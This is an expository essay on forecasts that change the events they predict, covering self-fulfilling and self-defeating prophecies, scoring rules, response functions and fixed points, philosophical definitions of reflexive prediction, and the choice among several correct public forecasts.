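# Forecasting questions whose outcome depends on the forecast

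## How a forecast can affect the event it describes

Some forecasts change the chance of the event they describe. If a respected analyst announces that a bank will probably fail, depositors may rush to withdraw their money. A traffic jam announced on the radio may never form, because drivers may take another road. A forecast-dependent question, also called a reflexive question, is one where forecasts or bets can affect the outcome or how the question's own rules settle it. Sociologists, economists and philosophers have written about such cases since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly without referring to each other's tools.

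In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) gave the standard example, a parable set in 1932. The Last National Bank is solvent, and a large part of its assets is easy to turn into cash. Then a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. No ordinary bank can repay every depositor at once, so when enough people believe the rumour and queue for their savings, the bank fails and the rumour comes true. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) describes the run step by step. One depositor believes the bank is insolvent and withdraws, which makes a second depositor more likely to believe it and withdraw too, and each person who joins the queue gives the next more reason to join. Merton also noted that the failure misleads people afterwards, because whoever spread the rumour can cite it as proof of having been right from the start, even though the bank would have lasted for years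 without the rumour.

A forecast can also prevent the event it predicts. A simulation from the University of Duisburg-Essen predicted jams on Germany's autobahns up to an hour ahead. Chavan (2004), in *Traffic Forecasting Models Taking Real Driving Into Account*, reported that this success had put the simulation in danger, because drivers were changing their routes in response to its predictions. If enough drivers avoid the road, the predicted jam does not happen. Merton mentioned this kind of case only in a footnote, where he called it a "suicidal prophecy". It is now more commonly called a self-defeating prophecy.

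### Probabilities, scores and prices

Merton's rumour was a flat assertion, whereas a probability forecast might give the bank a 30% chance (0.3) of closing before the end of the year. Someone later has to decide officially, under the question's written rules, which answer was right. Forecasters call this decision the resolution, and it isn't always obvious. If regulators merge a failing bank into a competitor over a weekend and every branch opens as usual on Monday, whether the bank "closed" depends on how the question's author worded the rules.

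A single 30% forecast is hard to call right or wrong, so people who run forecasting contests use a scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The best known is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who reports 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster who reports 0.5 scores 0.25 either way.

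The Brier score has a property that makes it useful for paying people. Suppose the true chance of the event is q, and the forecaster can do nothing to change it. The expected penalty for reporting p is then

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on the report, and the squared term vanishes when p = q, so the forecaster does best by reporting q. If q is 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and 0.25 for reporting 0.9. A payment rule is a proper scoring rule if a forecaster who cannot affect the event does best by reporting their true probability. Many reasonable-looking rules are not proper. If the penalty is the absolute difference between the report and the outcome, rather than its square, a forecaster who believes 70% has an expected penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% but only 0.30 for reporting 100%. This algebra treats q as fixed. On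 a forecast-dependent question, q can change when p changes, so a proper scoring rule no longer guarantees that honest reporting is best.

A prediction market produces probabilities through trading. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. At a price of 60 cents, a trader who thinks the chance is 70% expects to gain 10 cents on each contract and buys, which pushes the price up. A trader who thinks the chance is 50% sells, which pushes it down. The price tends to settle where neither buyers nor sellers expect a profit, so people read 60 cents as a 60% probability. This reading is approximate because fees, thin trading and having money locked up for months can hold the price some points away from what traders believe. In this section, a market price counts as a published forecast, though the traders who produce it have money at stake in the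 outcome.

### The response function

A single curve, the response function f(p), is enough to describe how an outcome depends on a forecast. It gives the probability that the event happens if the published forecast is p.

Suppose a bank has nervous depositors, and a published forecast p of its failure makes the true probability f(p) = 0.1 + 0.5p (the numbers are invented). If a newspaper publishes a 10% chance of failure, the true chance becomes 15%. If it publishes 60%, the true chance becomes 40%. The slope, 0.5, measures the strength of the forecast's influence, since each percentage point added to the forecast adds half a point to the true probability. A forecast is self-fulfilling when the slope is positive and self-defeating when it is negative. For the jam on the autobahn, the line might be f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p. A published forecast of 20% then gives a 68% chance of a jam, while a forecast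 of 80% makes drivers avoid the road and lowers the chance to 32%. Merton's example of an event that no forecast can influence was the return of Halley's comet, for which the slope is zero.

On the bank's line, only a forecast of 20% stays correct after publication, because f(0.2) = 0.2. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point, and not every curve has one.

The curve need not be straight. Depositors may ignore any forecast below 10% but rush to withdraw their money at 30%, in which case the slope varies along the curve. The curve also depends on who makes the forecast and who hears it. Van Basshuysen points out in *Performative Power in Science* that a prediction of bank failure has little power if few people hear it and fewer believe it, while the same prediction from influential and credible economists might have a great deal.

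The curve does not show the chance of the event if nobody publishes anything, which can differ from the chance after a published forecast of zero. A reporter's phone call to the bank, or the appearance of the bank's name on a forecasting site, might frighten depositors whatever the forecast is. In that case the curve is higher than the chance without publication, but it may still be flat. One dispute among philosophers depends on this distinction.

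### Four routes from the forecast to the outcome

An audience can change the outcome by reacting to the forecast, as the depositors and the drivers did, even if nobody in the audience wants that outcome. The depositors wanted their savings and the drivers wanted to get home. The failed bank and the empty road were side effects.

A forecast can affect an event when a decision-maker acts on it. In Austin, Texas, a regional road authority projected heavy traffic growth on the South MoPac highway and warned of gridlock unless the city spent $400 million on new lanes. Streetsblog's *How Traffic Growth Projections Become a Self-Fulfilling Prophesy* (2015) presents the projection as part of a familiar pattern in which planners build for the traffic they expect, and the extra road space can then attract it. Streetsblog campaigns on transport policy, and it was arguing about what would happen in Austin,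 without measurements of the outcome. The mechanism is clear enough, though, and it can just as easily make a forecast wrong, as when a government rescues a bank because its failure looks likely.

A bettor can influence the event to win the bet. For example, in a market on whether a spectator will interrupt a televised football match, someone who holds contracts worth $50,000 if it happens would have a reason to buy a ticket and climb the barrier.

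Finally, a question's rules can make the forecast itself determine the answer. Suppose a question on a website resolves "yes" if the median forecast on that same question is above 50% at closing time. The resolution then depends only on the final median, so f is 0 when that median is 50% or lower and 1 when it is higher.

The response function f(p) captures most of what matters when an audience or a decision-maker reacts to the published number. It captures less when a bettor tries to change the outcome, because the bettor's incentive also depends on how much money is at stake. If two markets both show 60 cents, but one has $500 at stake and the other has $5 million, only the larger one gives anybody much reason to interfere. A forecast can also affect an event by several routes at once. A market on a bank's failure may frighten depositors, prompt regulators to step in, and reward a trader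 for spreading rumours, and the slope that an observer sees is the sum of these effects.

### Attempts at a definition

Philosophers of science worried instead about what can be learned about a theory from an event that the theory's own prediction helped to bring about or prevent. To answer this, they first had to define which predictions count as influencing events in this way.

Roger Buck's 1963 article *Reflexive Predictions* starts with an example in which an agricultural economist predicts an oversupply of wheat and a fall in its price. Growers hear the forecast, believe it and move land to other uses, so the oversupply never comes. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, lists Buck's four conditions for a reflexive prediction. First, the prediction's truth or falsity would have been different if its publication status had been different. Second, that status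 was causally necessary for the people involved to hold the relevant beliefs. Third, those people believed the prediction and acted on it, or would have done so had they heard it. Fourth, something about the publication or its consequences was abnormal, or at least unexpected by the predictor, by the person who points out the reflexivity, or by that person's audience.

The last condition looks odd, but it rules out cases like a manager announcing a meeting for noon, which would otherwise seem to be a self-fulfilling prediction. Grünbaum (1963), in *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper "Reflexive Predictions"*, approved of the underlying distinction between normal and disturbed conditions. He and Buck disagreed about Merton's claim that predictions affect their own outcomes only in human affairs. Grünbaum had earlier offered a counterexample in which a computer predicts that a missile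 will miss its target, the prediction reaches the missile as new instructions, and the missile corrects its course and hits. Buck objected that the missile obeys orders and holds no beliefs. Grünbaum replied that he had been attacking Merton's account, not Buck's, and Buck concluded that they were talking past each other.

Harel thinks that verdict is fair, since the answer already followed from each man's definition. The response function f doesn't depend on either definition. If changing the computer's forecast changes the chance of a hit, f has a nonzero slope, whether the forecast acts through a belief or a circuit.

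In 1973 George Romanos reduced Buck's list to one condition. He held that a prediction is reflexive if and only if its "formulation/dissemination style", meaning how the predictor words and spreads it, helps cause it to come true or false. This removed the conditions about beliefs and surprise. His definition became the accepted one, and discussion then largely stopped for over thirty years.

Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, attributes the silence to the definition. Romanos had explained "causal factor" to mean that spreading the prediction is sufficient, under the existing conditions, to bring about the event. Kopec argues that this excludes every case in which chance plays a part. In his example, Smith leads Jones by nine votes among people who have decided, and ten more voters will each toss a coin. Jones can win only if all ten vote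 for him. An analyst then predicts on television that Jones will win, and 18 people who had not meant to vote turn out for him. Jones now leads by nine and loses only if all ten coin-tossers vote for Smith. The broadcast has raised his chance of winning from below 0.1% to above 99.9%. Yet it was not sufficient for his victory, because all ten tosses could still have gone against him, so on Kopec's reading of Romanos the prediction was not reflexive.

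A defender of Romanos could count how the coins actually land among "the conditions that obtain", which would make the broadcast sufficient. But then nobody could tell whether a prediction was reflexive until the event was over, which is too late to decide whether to publish it or how to score it. Kopec offers a better repair. He keeps the term *strongly reflexive* for predictions that publication is sufficient to switch from false to true or from true to false, and calls a prediction *weakly reflexive* if publication is sufficient to change the probability of the event. Strongly reflexive predictions are a subset of weakly reflexive ones, and weak reflexivity comes in degrees.

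The change matters for anyone who judges forecasters by whether their predictions come true. If publication guarantees the event, the event is no evidence for the theory behind the prediction, because it would have happened even if the theory were false. In weak cases, where publication influences the event without guaranteeing it, the influence can strengthen, weaken or reverse the evidence. Kopec imagines three voters, A, B and C, who toss coins between candidates X and Y. An analyst hypothesises that A will vote for X, and so predicts that X will win. If the voters never hear the prediction, X wins with probability 3/4 when the hypothesis is true and 1/4 when it is false, so a win for X favours the hypothesis by 3 to 1. If the analyst announces the prediction over a loudspeaker and B votes for X as a result, the ratio falls to 2 to 1. If the announcement instead makes A vote first and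 openly, and B and C both back X if A does not, X wins with probability 3/4 when the hypothesis is true and with certainty when it is false, so a win for X counts against the hypothesis. If B and C instead follow A whenever A picks X, the ratio rises to 4 to 1. An observer therefore has to know how a forecast influenced the event, not just that it did, to tell which way to correct the forecaster's record.

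Critics have called Kopec's definition both too wide and too narrow. Harel thinks that it, like Romanos's, includes cases that have nothing to do with anyone's reaction to the prediction. Suppose a scholar predicts how many papers a field's open journals will publish, and prints the prediction in one of those journals. Without that article, the count would have been one short, so the prediction makes itself true even if nobody reads it. It is reflexive by Kopec's test, which compares publication with silence. But printing *any* number would have added the same one paper, so f is flat and the prediction's strength of influence is zero. The scholar only has to include the article in the predicted count.

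Lowe (2018), in *The Significance of Self-Fulfilling Science*, argues that Kopec's measure is too narrow. In experiments from 1981, Marwell and Ames asked people to contribute to a common fund. A strict economic theory predicted that they would give nothing. Most groups gave between 40% and 60% of their resources, and graduate students of economics gave about 20%. Whether economics training makes people selfish or selfish people choose economics is still in dispute, but Lowe asks us to imagine that the economics students gave less because they had heard the prediction. The prediction would then have brought their behaviour much closer to what the theory describes, but it would still be false, and the probability of exactly zero contributions, which is what Kopec would measure, would hardly have changed. The objection is sound for predictions of quantities, but a better choice of threshold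 removes much of it for probability questions. For example, the chance that the average contribution falls below 30% could change a great deal.

Besides causation, Biggs requires that at least some of the people involved misunderstand the process and think their belief merely reflects the facts. This requirement separates a bank run from driving on the left in Britain, where drivers know that the rule holds because everyone else follows it. It is a reasonable way to define a topic in sociology, but a forecaster cannot rely on it, because a depositor who knows that the bank is sound still has good reason to withdraw money if the neighbours are withdrawing theirs.

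Harel's own definition applies the term "self-defeating" to a theory together with the people who react to it. A theory is self-defeating if its earlier predictions came true, people then came to believe a later one, and their reaction to that belief was enough to make the prediction false. This definition is useful in practice because a scientist can look up whether the earlier predictions came true, whereas the definitions of Buck, Romanos and Kopec all depend on what would have happened without publication, which nobody can observe. But Harel's definition still depends partly on something unobservable, because saying that the reaction made the prediction false, rather than the weather or a war, is a claim about what would have happened without that reaction.

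### Two hard cases

Suppose a bank is insolvent and regulators plan to close it on Friday. An analyst predicts its collapse, depositors run, and it shuts on Wednesday. The forecast changed how the bank failed but not whether it failed. Read literally, Romanos's account makes this forecast self-fulfilling, because publishing it was sufficient to bring about the collapse. Kopec raises this problem and disagrees, arguing that a self-fulfilling prediction has to change whether the outcome occurs. His definitions exclude the case, as do Buck's condition that the truth-value would have been different without the prediction and Biggs's test of changing the belief to see whether the outcome changes. The response function f also excludes it, because for the question "Will the bank close this month?" f equals 1 whatever the forecast.

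If the question is instead "Will the bank close before Thursday?", the forecast becomes strongly self-fulfilling, even though the events, the analyst and the queue are the same. Forecast-dependence is therefore a property of the question, not of the event alone. The philosophers mostly wrote about predictions in the abstract, so they had little occasion to notice how much forecast-dependence can vary with the date in the question.

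A warning can prevent the event it predicts if people heed it. From the late 1970s, many zoologists expected the snow leopard to die out soon. Governments and conservation groups responded, numbers steadied, and in 2017 the International Union for Conservation of Nature stopped classing the species as endangered. Harel treats this as a clear case of a self-defeating prediction and uses it to argue against the idea that such predictions are a problem only for the social sciences. An asteroid forecast would be another case if it prompted an engineer to invent a way of deflecting the asteroid. Merton was right that predicting a comet's return doesn't change its orbit, but only because nobody can reach the comet.

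Romanos's definition covers the leopard prediction if the warning was enough to save the species. Under Kopec's definition, the prediction was weakly self-defeating if the warning merely reduced the chance of extinction, and it would have been so even if the species had died out. Buck's definition requires something abnormal or unexpected to happen. Conservationists usually publish such warnings in the hope that somebody will act, and if everybody expected the rescue, the prediction was not reflexive. Whether it qualifies then depends on who was surprised, which seems the wrong test.

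None of the definitions measures how wrong the warning was. In an invented example, zoologists publish an 80% chance that the leopard will go extinct within twenty years, which would be correct if the world ignored them. People respond to the warning and the chance drops to 20%, so f(0.8) = 0.2. If the leopard survives, the zoologists' Brier score is 0.64, much worse than the 0.25 of a colleague who said 50%, even though their forecast saved the animal. Kopec recognized that his framework did not cover statements like "there is a 90% chance", and left the problem with scoring rules such as the Brier score to others. The response function at least gives the size of the error, which is the 60-point difference between the published probability and the one that resulted from publishing it. To avoid that error, the zoologists would have needed to publish a forecast p with f(p) = p, which is possible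 only if such a p exists.

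## When a correct public forecast exists

Economists once doubted that anyone could publish a correct forecast of something people react to. Oskar Morgenstern described the difficulty, an infinite regress, in a 1928 book on economic forecasting. On the autobahn line, f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p, publishing an 80% chance of a jam lowers the chance to 32%. If the forecaster publishes 32% instead, drivers come back and the chance rises to 60.8%. Publishing 60.8% lowers it to 43.5%. Every correction sets off a new reaction, so it seems the forecaster can never publish a correct number.

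*The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) offered a solution to this problem. A forecaster who knows how drivers react to a forecast can calculate which forecast will still be correct after they react. In this example, that forecast is 50%, the solution of p = 0.8 − 0.6p. If the forecaster publishes 50% at the outset, the chance of a jam will be 50%.

Grunberg and Modigliani's example was the price of a commodity. Suppliers who hear a public prediction of the price adjust their plans, which changes the price. Herbert Simon reached the same result in the same year for election polls, which can win votes for the leader or for the underdog. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, writes that both papers showed that at least one correct public prediction exists if the response function is continuous and bounded. Grunberg and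 Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in social forecasting is getting an unpublished forecast right, and that publishing it adds little difficulty.

If the forecast is a single probability p and the resulting probability f(p) changes continuously with it, at least one correct forecast exists. On a graph of f(p) against p, a forecast is correct where the curve meets the diagonal f(p) = p. The curve starts on or above the diagonal because f(0) cannot be below 0, and it ends on or below the diagonal because f(1) cannot be above 1. A continuous curve has no jumps, so it must touch the diagonal somewhere. This is the simplest case of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which holds in any number of dimensions and so also covers forecasts that divide 100% among several outcomes.

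Unlike a probability, which lies between 0 and 1, a price may have no upper limit. If publishing a wheat price always pushed the real price a dollar above the published one, the curve would run parallel to the diagonal, so no forecast would be right.

Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem shows that a correct value exists, whether or not a series of corrections would ever reach it. Roger Buck, whose definition of reflexive predictions started the philosophers' debate, misread it as saying that the forecaster publishes one failed prediction after another until the series settles on a correct value. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) called this a tempting mistake in *Reflexive Prediction*. On the autobahn line, the corrections do approach 50%. On the line f(p) = 1 − p, 50% is also correct, but the corrections do not approach it. A forecast of 20% produces 80%, a forecast of 80% produces 20%, and the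 forecaster alternates between the two forever.

### Contrary audiences

A forecaster who may only announce "yes" or "no" is not guaranteed a correct forecast. Suppose a host has to announce whether a guest will come to a party, and the guest will do the opposite of whatever the host announces. Either announcement will be wrong. If the host may instead announce a probability p, and the guest then comes with probability 1 − p, an announcement of 50% is correct.

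The guest's response also has to change gradually with the forecast. If she comes whenever the host announces less than 50% and stays at home otherwise, f jumps from 1 to 0 at 50% and never meets the diagonal. Any forecast the host announces, from 0% to 100%, will then be wrong. A large audience usually responds more smoothly than a single guest because its members have different tipping points. For example, some drivers avoid a road at a 20% chance of a jam, while others still take it at 70%.

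A correct forecast may also tell people very little. The host's 50% is right, but nobody could plan the catering with it.

### Voters come in whole numbers

The mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected to Simon's use of continuous variables. Votes come in whole numbers, so a candidate's share of the vote moves in steps, and Brouwer's theorem does not apply to functions with steps. The cosmologist John Barrow criticised Simon's argument in his book *Impossibility*, then repeated Aubert's point in a letter to a newspaper in 1998. Simon (1997) returned to the question in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction*.

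The objection is right about exact equality, but it matters little in a large electorate. Suppose ten million people vote and, as the published forecast of a candidate's share rises, no more than a thousand of them switch at any single value. The curve then has no jump larger than a hundredth of a percentage point, so it must pass within that distance of the diagonal. Some forecast of the vote share is therefore correct to within a hundredth of a point, far closer than any poll can get. For a forecast of the probability that the candidate wins, even this gap may disappear, because although a voter's final choice is all or nothing, her chance of turning out can change gradually with what she reads.

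When many people share one threshold, or one powerful person has a threshold, the outcome can jump so much that no forecast is even roughly right. For example, an official might step in as soon as a published forecast passes a fixed level.

Aubert also objected that mathematics alone cannot establish facts, even facts about what is possible. But the theorem shows only that a correct forecast exists if the audience's response is continuous, and whether a particular audience responds continuously is an empirical question. Aubert's other objection was that the proof is redundant, because everybody already knows that published election forecasts sometimes come true. They do, but a forecast that comes true in an election it hardly influenced is no evidence that a forecast can come true in an election it strongly influences.

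### Knowing the curve

Even if a correct forecast exists, someone has to find it. Palacio-Vera stresses that the 1954 argument assumes the forecaster knows the whole response function, including how far people will believe the forecast. The correct forecast is different for each degree of belief.

In the autobahn example, if half of the drivers who used to react now ignore the forecast, the slope changes from −0.6 to −0.3 and the line becomes f(p) = 0.8 − 0.3p. The correct forecast moves from 50% to about 62%. A forecaster who does not notice the change and still publishes 50% will see jams 65% of the time.

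Strong self-fulfilling influence makes the correct forecast hard to locate, but it also keeps the error from a wrong forecast small. Suppose a bank's response function is f(p) = 0.05 + 0.9p, so that a forecast of 50% is correct. If depositors are slightly more nervous and the function is really f(p) = 0.06 + 0.9p, the correct forecast rises by ten points to 60%. But a forecaster who still publishes 50% is off by only one point, since the chance of failure is then 51%. In general, if the line has slope s and the published forecast is d points away from the fixed point, the forecast misses the true probability by (1 − s) × d points. With a slope of 0.9, the miss is a tenth of d. Self-defeating influence makes errors more conspicuous. With the autobahn's slope of −0.6, the miss is 1.6 times d, so publishing 60% rather than the correct 50% leads to a 44% chance of a jam and an error of 16 points.

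A series of slightly wrong forecasts can also keep a market from reaching equilibrium. Palacio-Vera describes how K. W. Rothschild extended Grunberg and Modigliani's work in 1964 using the "cobweb" model of farm prices. In this model, this year's expected price determines how much farmers produce for the next harvest. If the public prediction was perfect and the market was stable, the price swung less and less until it reached equilibrium, but if the prediction was imperfect, the price never reached it, however much or little farmers believed the prediction.

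Jordan (1980), in *On the Predictability of Economic Events*, studied Grunberg and Modigliani's question in a model of a whole economy in which people exchange goods under uncertainty. The main result was that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

An invented example shows one way the forecaster's data can make a correct public forecast impossible. A forecaster and some wheat traders have read a confidential harvest report, which is equally likely to be good or bad. The other traders have not read it. Everybody sees the public forecast of the wheat price and then places orders. If the other traders remain uninformed, the price is $5 after a good report and $6 after a bad one. If they learned the report's contents, their orders would offset everyone else's and the price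 would be $5.50 in both cases.

Suppose the forecaster publishes $5 after a good report and $6 after a bad one. Traders can then infer the report from the forecast, and the price is $5.50. If the forecaster publishes $5.50 in both cases, traders learn nothing, and the price is $5 or $6. A forecaster who ignored the report could correctly publish even odds on $5 and $6, but one who uses it has no correct forecast to publish. Continuity fails because two forecasts one cent apart reveal the report as completely as two that are a dollar apart. The response function f represents a forecast as a number that people react to, and it can be inadequate when people also use the number to infer what the forecaster knows.

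Forecasters should worry more about their forecast changing the outcome when they have inside information. If traders' expectations already match the best available theory, as some economists assume, a forecast built on common knowledge should change very little.

### Three correct forecasts of one bank run

So far each curve has had one fixed point or none. A curve can also have several. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper that publishes the probability of a run on a bank, which readers use to decide whether to withdraw their money. The response function is

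f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so f(p) = p at those three values and nowhere else. The newspaper can publish 10%, 60% or 90% and be exactly right each time. Other forecasts give these results:

| Published chance of a run | Resulting chance of a run |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 24.6% |
| 50% | 47.6% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 70% | 71.8% |
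| 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 94.6% |

Forecasts on this curve are off by at most 8.1 percentage points, and those between 10% and 90% by at most 5.4. A newspaper could therefore publish almost any number and still have a respectable record. But the bank's chance of a run ranges from under 10% to over 90%, depending on the number published. So checking only whether such forecasts come true reveals little about how much they affect the outcome.

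The three fixed points behave differently if the newspaper keeps revising its forecast, each time publishing the probability that resulted from the previous one. Starting from 50%, the first four revisions are 47.6%, 44.6%, 41.0% and 36.7%, and the tenth is about 12%. Starting from 70%, they are 71.8%, 73.8%, 75.9% and 78.1%, and the tenth is 88%. The forecasts approach 10% from any starting point below 60% and 90% from any starting point above it.

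The slope of f at each fixed point explains this. Close to a fixed point, each round of revision multiplies the remaining gap by that slope. The slope is 0.4 at 10% and 0.64 at 90%, so gaps shrink there. At 60% it is 1.225, so a gap grows by more than a fifth every round. Mathematicians call 10% and 90% stable and 60% unstable. A newspaper that publishes 60% once and never revises it has still made an accurate forecast, although it couldn't have found 60% by trial and error. If it had published 61% by mistake, the chance of a run would have been 61.2%.

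If the slope of f never exceeds some number smaller than 1 in absolute value, there is exactly one fixed point. If there were two, 30 points apart, moving the forecast from one to the other would have to move the true probability by 30 points, but with a slope below 1 it moves by less. This is a case of Banach's fixed-point theorem, which also guarantees that repeated revision converges to the fixed point from any starting forecast. For the nervous bank, where f(p) = 0.1 + 0.5p, a newspaper that begins at 80% revises its forecast to 50%, 35%, 27.5% and so on, halving its distance from the correct 20% each time.

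A self-defeating forecast can't have more than one correct value, however strong its influence, because a continuous curve that slopes downward everywhere crosses the rising diagonal exactly once. Strong self-defeating influence makes the crossing hard to reach because each correction overshoots, but a forecaster can avoid this by making smaller corrections. For example, on the line f(p) = 1 − p, a forecast of 20% leads to a probability of 80%, and a forecaster who moves only halfway from 20% to 80% lands on the correct value, 50%. Multiple correct forecasts can exist only if the influence is self-fulfilling and strong, with a slope of at least 1 over part of the range.

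### People who copy and people who do the opposite

Whether a real curve slopes up or down depends on who is reacting. Palacio-Vera models this with two kinds of people, "trackers", who do what they expect most others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. Bank depositors are trackers because they leave their money in only if they expect enough others to. Drivers choosing between two equally good roads are hermits, since each wants the road that most others avoid.

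After each round, the people in the model correct some or all of the error in their expectations. If everybody is a hermit and corrects the whole error, behaviour swings back and forth forever, as the forecasts did on the line f(p) = 1 − p. If they correct only part of it, the swings die down and behaviour settles at a level that depends on people's incentives and no longer on their expectations. Adding trackers to a group of hermits at first makes the swings smaller. With equal numbers of each, the two reactions cancel and the group settles after one round of correction. With more trackers than hermits, it approaches the same level gradually from one side. In a group made up only of trackers, behaviour stays at whatever level people expect.

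Palacio-Vera concludes that the 1954 result holds only when a significant share of the group are hermits. In such a group, a forecaster doesn't need to know how many people will believe the forecast, because any disturbance it causes fades as people correct their errors. In a group of trackers, an unpublished forecast is generally hopeless, because expectations can shift without warning. A published forecast, whatever number it gives, is correct if everyone believes it.

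The first of these conclusions depends on repetition. Drivers choose a road every morning and can learn from the previous day, and the forecast comes true once their choices have settled, provided nothing else has changed in the meantime. Depositors whose bank has failed can't choose again. The forecaster of a one-off event is in the position Grunberg and Modigliani described and needs to know the curve.

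The second conclusion, that no correct public forecast is possible when people only partly believe it, is too strong in one respect. Palacio-Vera draws it from an example in which a forecaster publicly predicts that 7/8 of a group of trackers will cooperate, knowing that the real share will be half the published one. The private forecast of 7/16 then comes true and the public one does not. But if the outcome is always half the published figure, then f(p) = p/2, and a published forecast of zero is correct. Brouwer's theorem still holds, but the only correct public forecast is that nobody will cooperate, which a forecaster who wants cooperation would not want to publish.

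The model also can't produce anything like the newspaper's three fixed points, because Palacio-Vera assumes linear relationships and no thresholds. Palacio-Vera acknowledges both assumptions as limitations. Real bank runs probably have thresholds.

### Choosing among correct forecasts

Suppose the newspaper knows its curve and wants only to be honest. Should it publish 10%, 60% or 90%?

Philosophers have discussed a version of this question in which an unpublished belief affects the event. Hilary Greaves set out several such cases in 2013, using "credence" to mean a degree of belief between 0 and 1. In Promotion, Alice's insecure boss is more likely to promote her if she seems to lack confidence, and she is bad at pretending. If her credence that she will be promoted is x, her chance of promotion is 1 − x. In Leap, Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and confidence helps him. If his credence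 that he will succeed is x, his chance of success is also x.

Promotion has the same response function as the contrary party guest, so only a credence of 50% matches the chance it produces. In Leap, f(p) = p, so every credence matches. Greaves reports feeling pulled two ways about Bob. His credence will match his chance of success whatever he believes. But if he is certain that he will succeed, or certain that he will fall, his belief will also match what happens, whereas a credence of 50% will be off by 50 percentage points either way.

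One way to decide is to treat adopting a belief as an act and ask which act leads to the most accuracy. Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by how good the outcome is likely to be, given that the agent performs it, while causal decision theory counts only what the act would cause. The two can give different answers when a belief is only a symptom of something else. If gloomy people tend to work at weak banks, a clerk's gloom is evidence that her bank is weak, but cheering up won't strengthen the bank. In Promotion and Leap, the credence causes the chance, so the two theories agree.

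Under the Brier score, Alice's expected penalty for credence x is (1 − x)³ + x³, which is lowest at 50%. Bob's is x(1 − x)² + (1 − x)x² = x(1 − x), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. So under both theories Bob should be certain, but it makes no difference whether he is certain that he will clear the chasm or certain that he will fall into it.

Greaves's most awkward case, Imps, involves several beliefs at once. Emily can see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and each will come out with probability 1 − 0.5x, where x is her credence that the first child is there. If she believes her eyes, each of the ten has a 50% chance of coming out, and her total expected Brier penalty across the eleven beliefs is 2.5. If she instead gives the first child's presence zero credence, all ten are certain to come out and she can predict them perfectly.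 Her total penalty is then 1, all from the one belief she knows to be false, so it seems that she should deny what she sees if she is seeking accuracy.

Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, reply that this evaluates the wrong thing. They borrow Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in his action, but if the detective then writes down butter, the mistake is in the record. They argue that beliefs are like the detective's record: they should fit the world, and changing the world to fit a belief doesn't count in the belief's favor. They compare the accuracy-seeking believer to someone who always buys his partner socks and slips her a pill that makes her want them. She gets what she wants, but that doesn't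 make him good at choosing presents.

Konek and Levinstein therefore ask whether a person who holds a credence, and knows the chances that result from holding it, would judge some other credence more accurate. If so, the credence fails their test. Emily fails if she disbelieves in the child, because she knows the child is there. Alice fails at any credence except 50%. Bob passes at every credence, because his credence always matches his chance. They also consider a harsher boss, who is certain to promote Alice if her credence is below 50% and certain not to otherwise. This is the contrary guest case with a threshold, and every credence fails. They accept that Alice can't be rational here whatever she believes, and they blame the world for it.

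The reply handles Emily's case well but does not help with Bob's. It gives a test for beliefs, and Konek and Levinstein acknowledge that the test does not tell anyone what to do. The newspaper has to act, and readers will react to what it publishes even if the editor's private beliefs are faultless. Applied to publication, the test amounts to the condition f(p) = p, which 10%, 60% and 90% all satisfy.

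Seeking accuracy also fails to determine which correct forecast to publish. A forecaster who publishes a fixed point p has an expected Brier penalty of p(1 − p), which is 0.24 for the newspaper's 60% and 0.09 for both 10% and 90%. This counts against 60% if sharper forecasts are better, but it leaves 10% and 90% tied. Other scoring rules can break the tie, or give a better expected score to a forecast that isn't a fixed point, but a difference in score is no reason to think that one correct forecast is more honest than another.

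Oesterheld and colleagues take fixed points as their standard of honesty, because readers can rely on a forecast that stays true after publication. They add that a forecaster ideally should not think about how to influence the world, but that one who does should choose good fixed points over bad ones. A forecaster can avoid choosing deliberately by following a fixed procedure, such as starting from last week's forecast and revising it until it stops changing. The newspaper would then arrive at 10% if last week's forecast was below 60% and at 90% if it was above, so the bank's fate would depend on an old forecast that may have been made with little thought.

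If the editor chooses deliberately, the obvious reason to publish 10% is that the bank will then probably stay open and people will keep their savings. This is a good reason, and publishing 10% is honest because the forecast is accurate once it is in print. But the choice depends on a judgement about what should happen to the bank, and someone who had bet on the bank's failure could publish 90%, which would be equally accurate.

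## How much public forecasts change elections and other outcomes

The newspaper could decide its bank's fate because its hypothetical readers reacted so strongly to what it published. Real audiences may react much less. Most research on this concerns elections, where a forecast could help or hurt the leading candidate. If voters like to join the side that looks likely to win (a bandwagon effect), a higher forecast helps the leader and f slopes upwards. If the leader's supporters decide that the race is safe and stay at home, or the other side's supporters become alarmed and turn out, f slopes downwards.

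To measure directly how much forecasts change election results, someone would have to publish different forecasts for many similar elections and compare the results. Some researchers have instead tested whether a forecast changes what people believe about a race, and others whether such a belief changes what people do. A forecast affects the result only if both happen, and the size of the effect then depends on how many people see the forecast and how close the race is.

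### From forecast to belief

A candidate with a small lead in the polls can have a high probability of winning. If polls put a candidate at 52% of the vote with a standard error of 2 points, the candidate has about an 84% chance of winning. Readers may get very different impressions of the same race from these two numbers.

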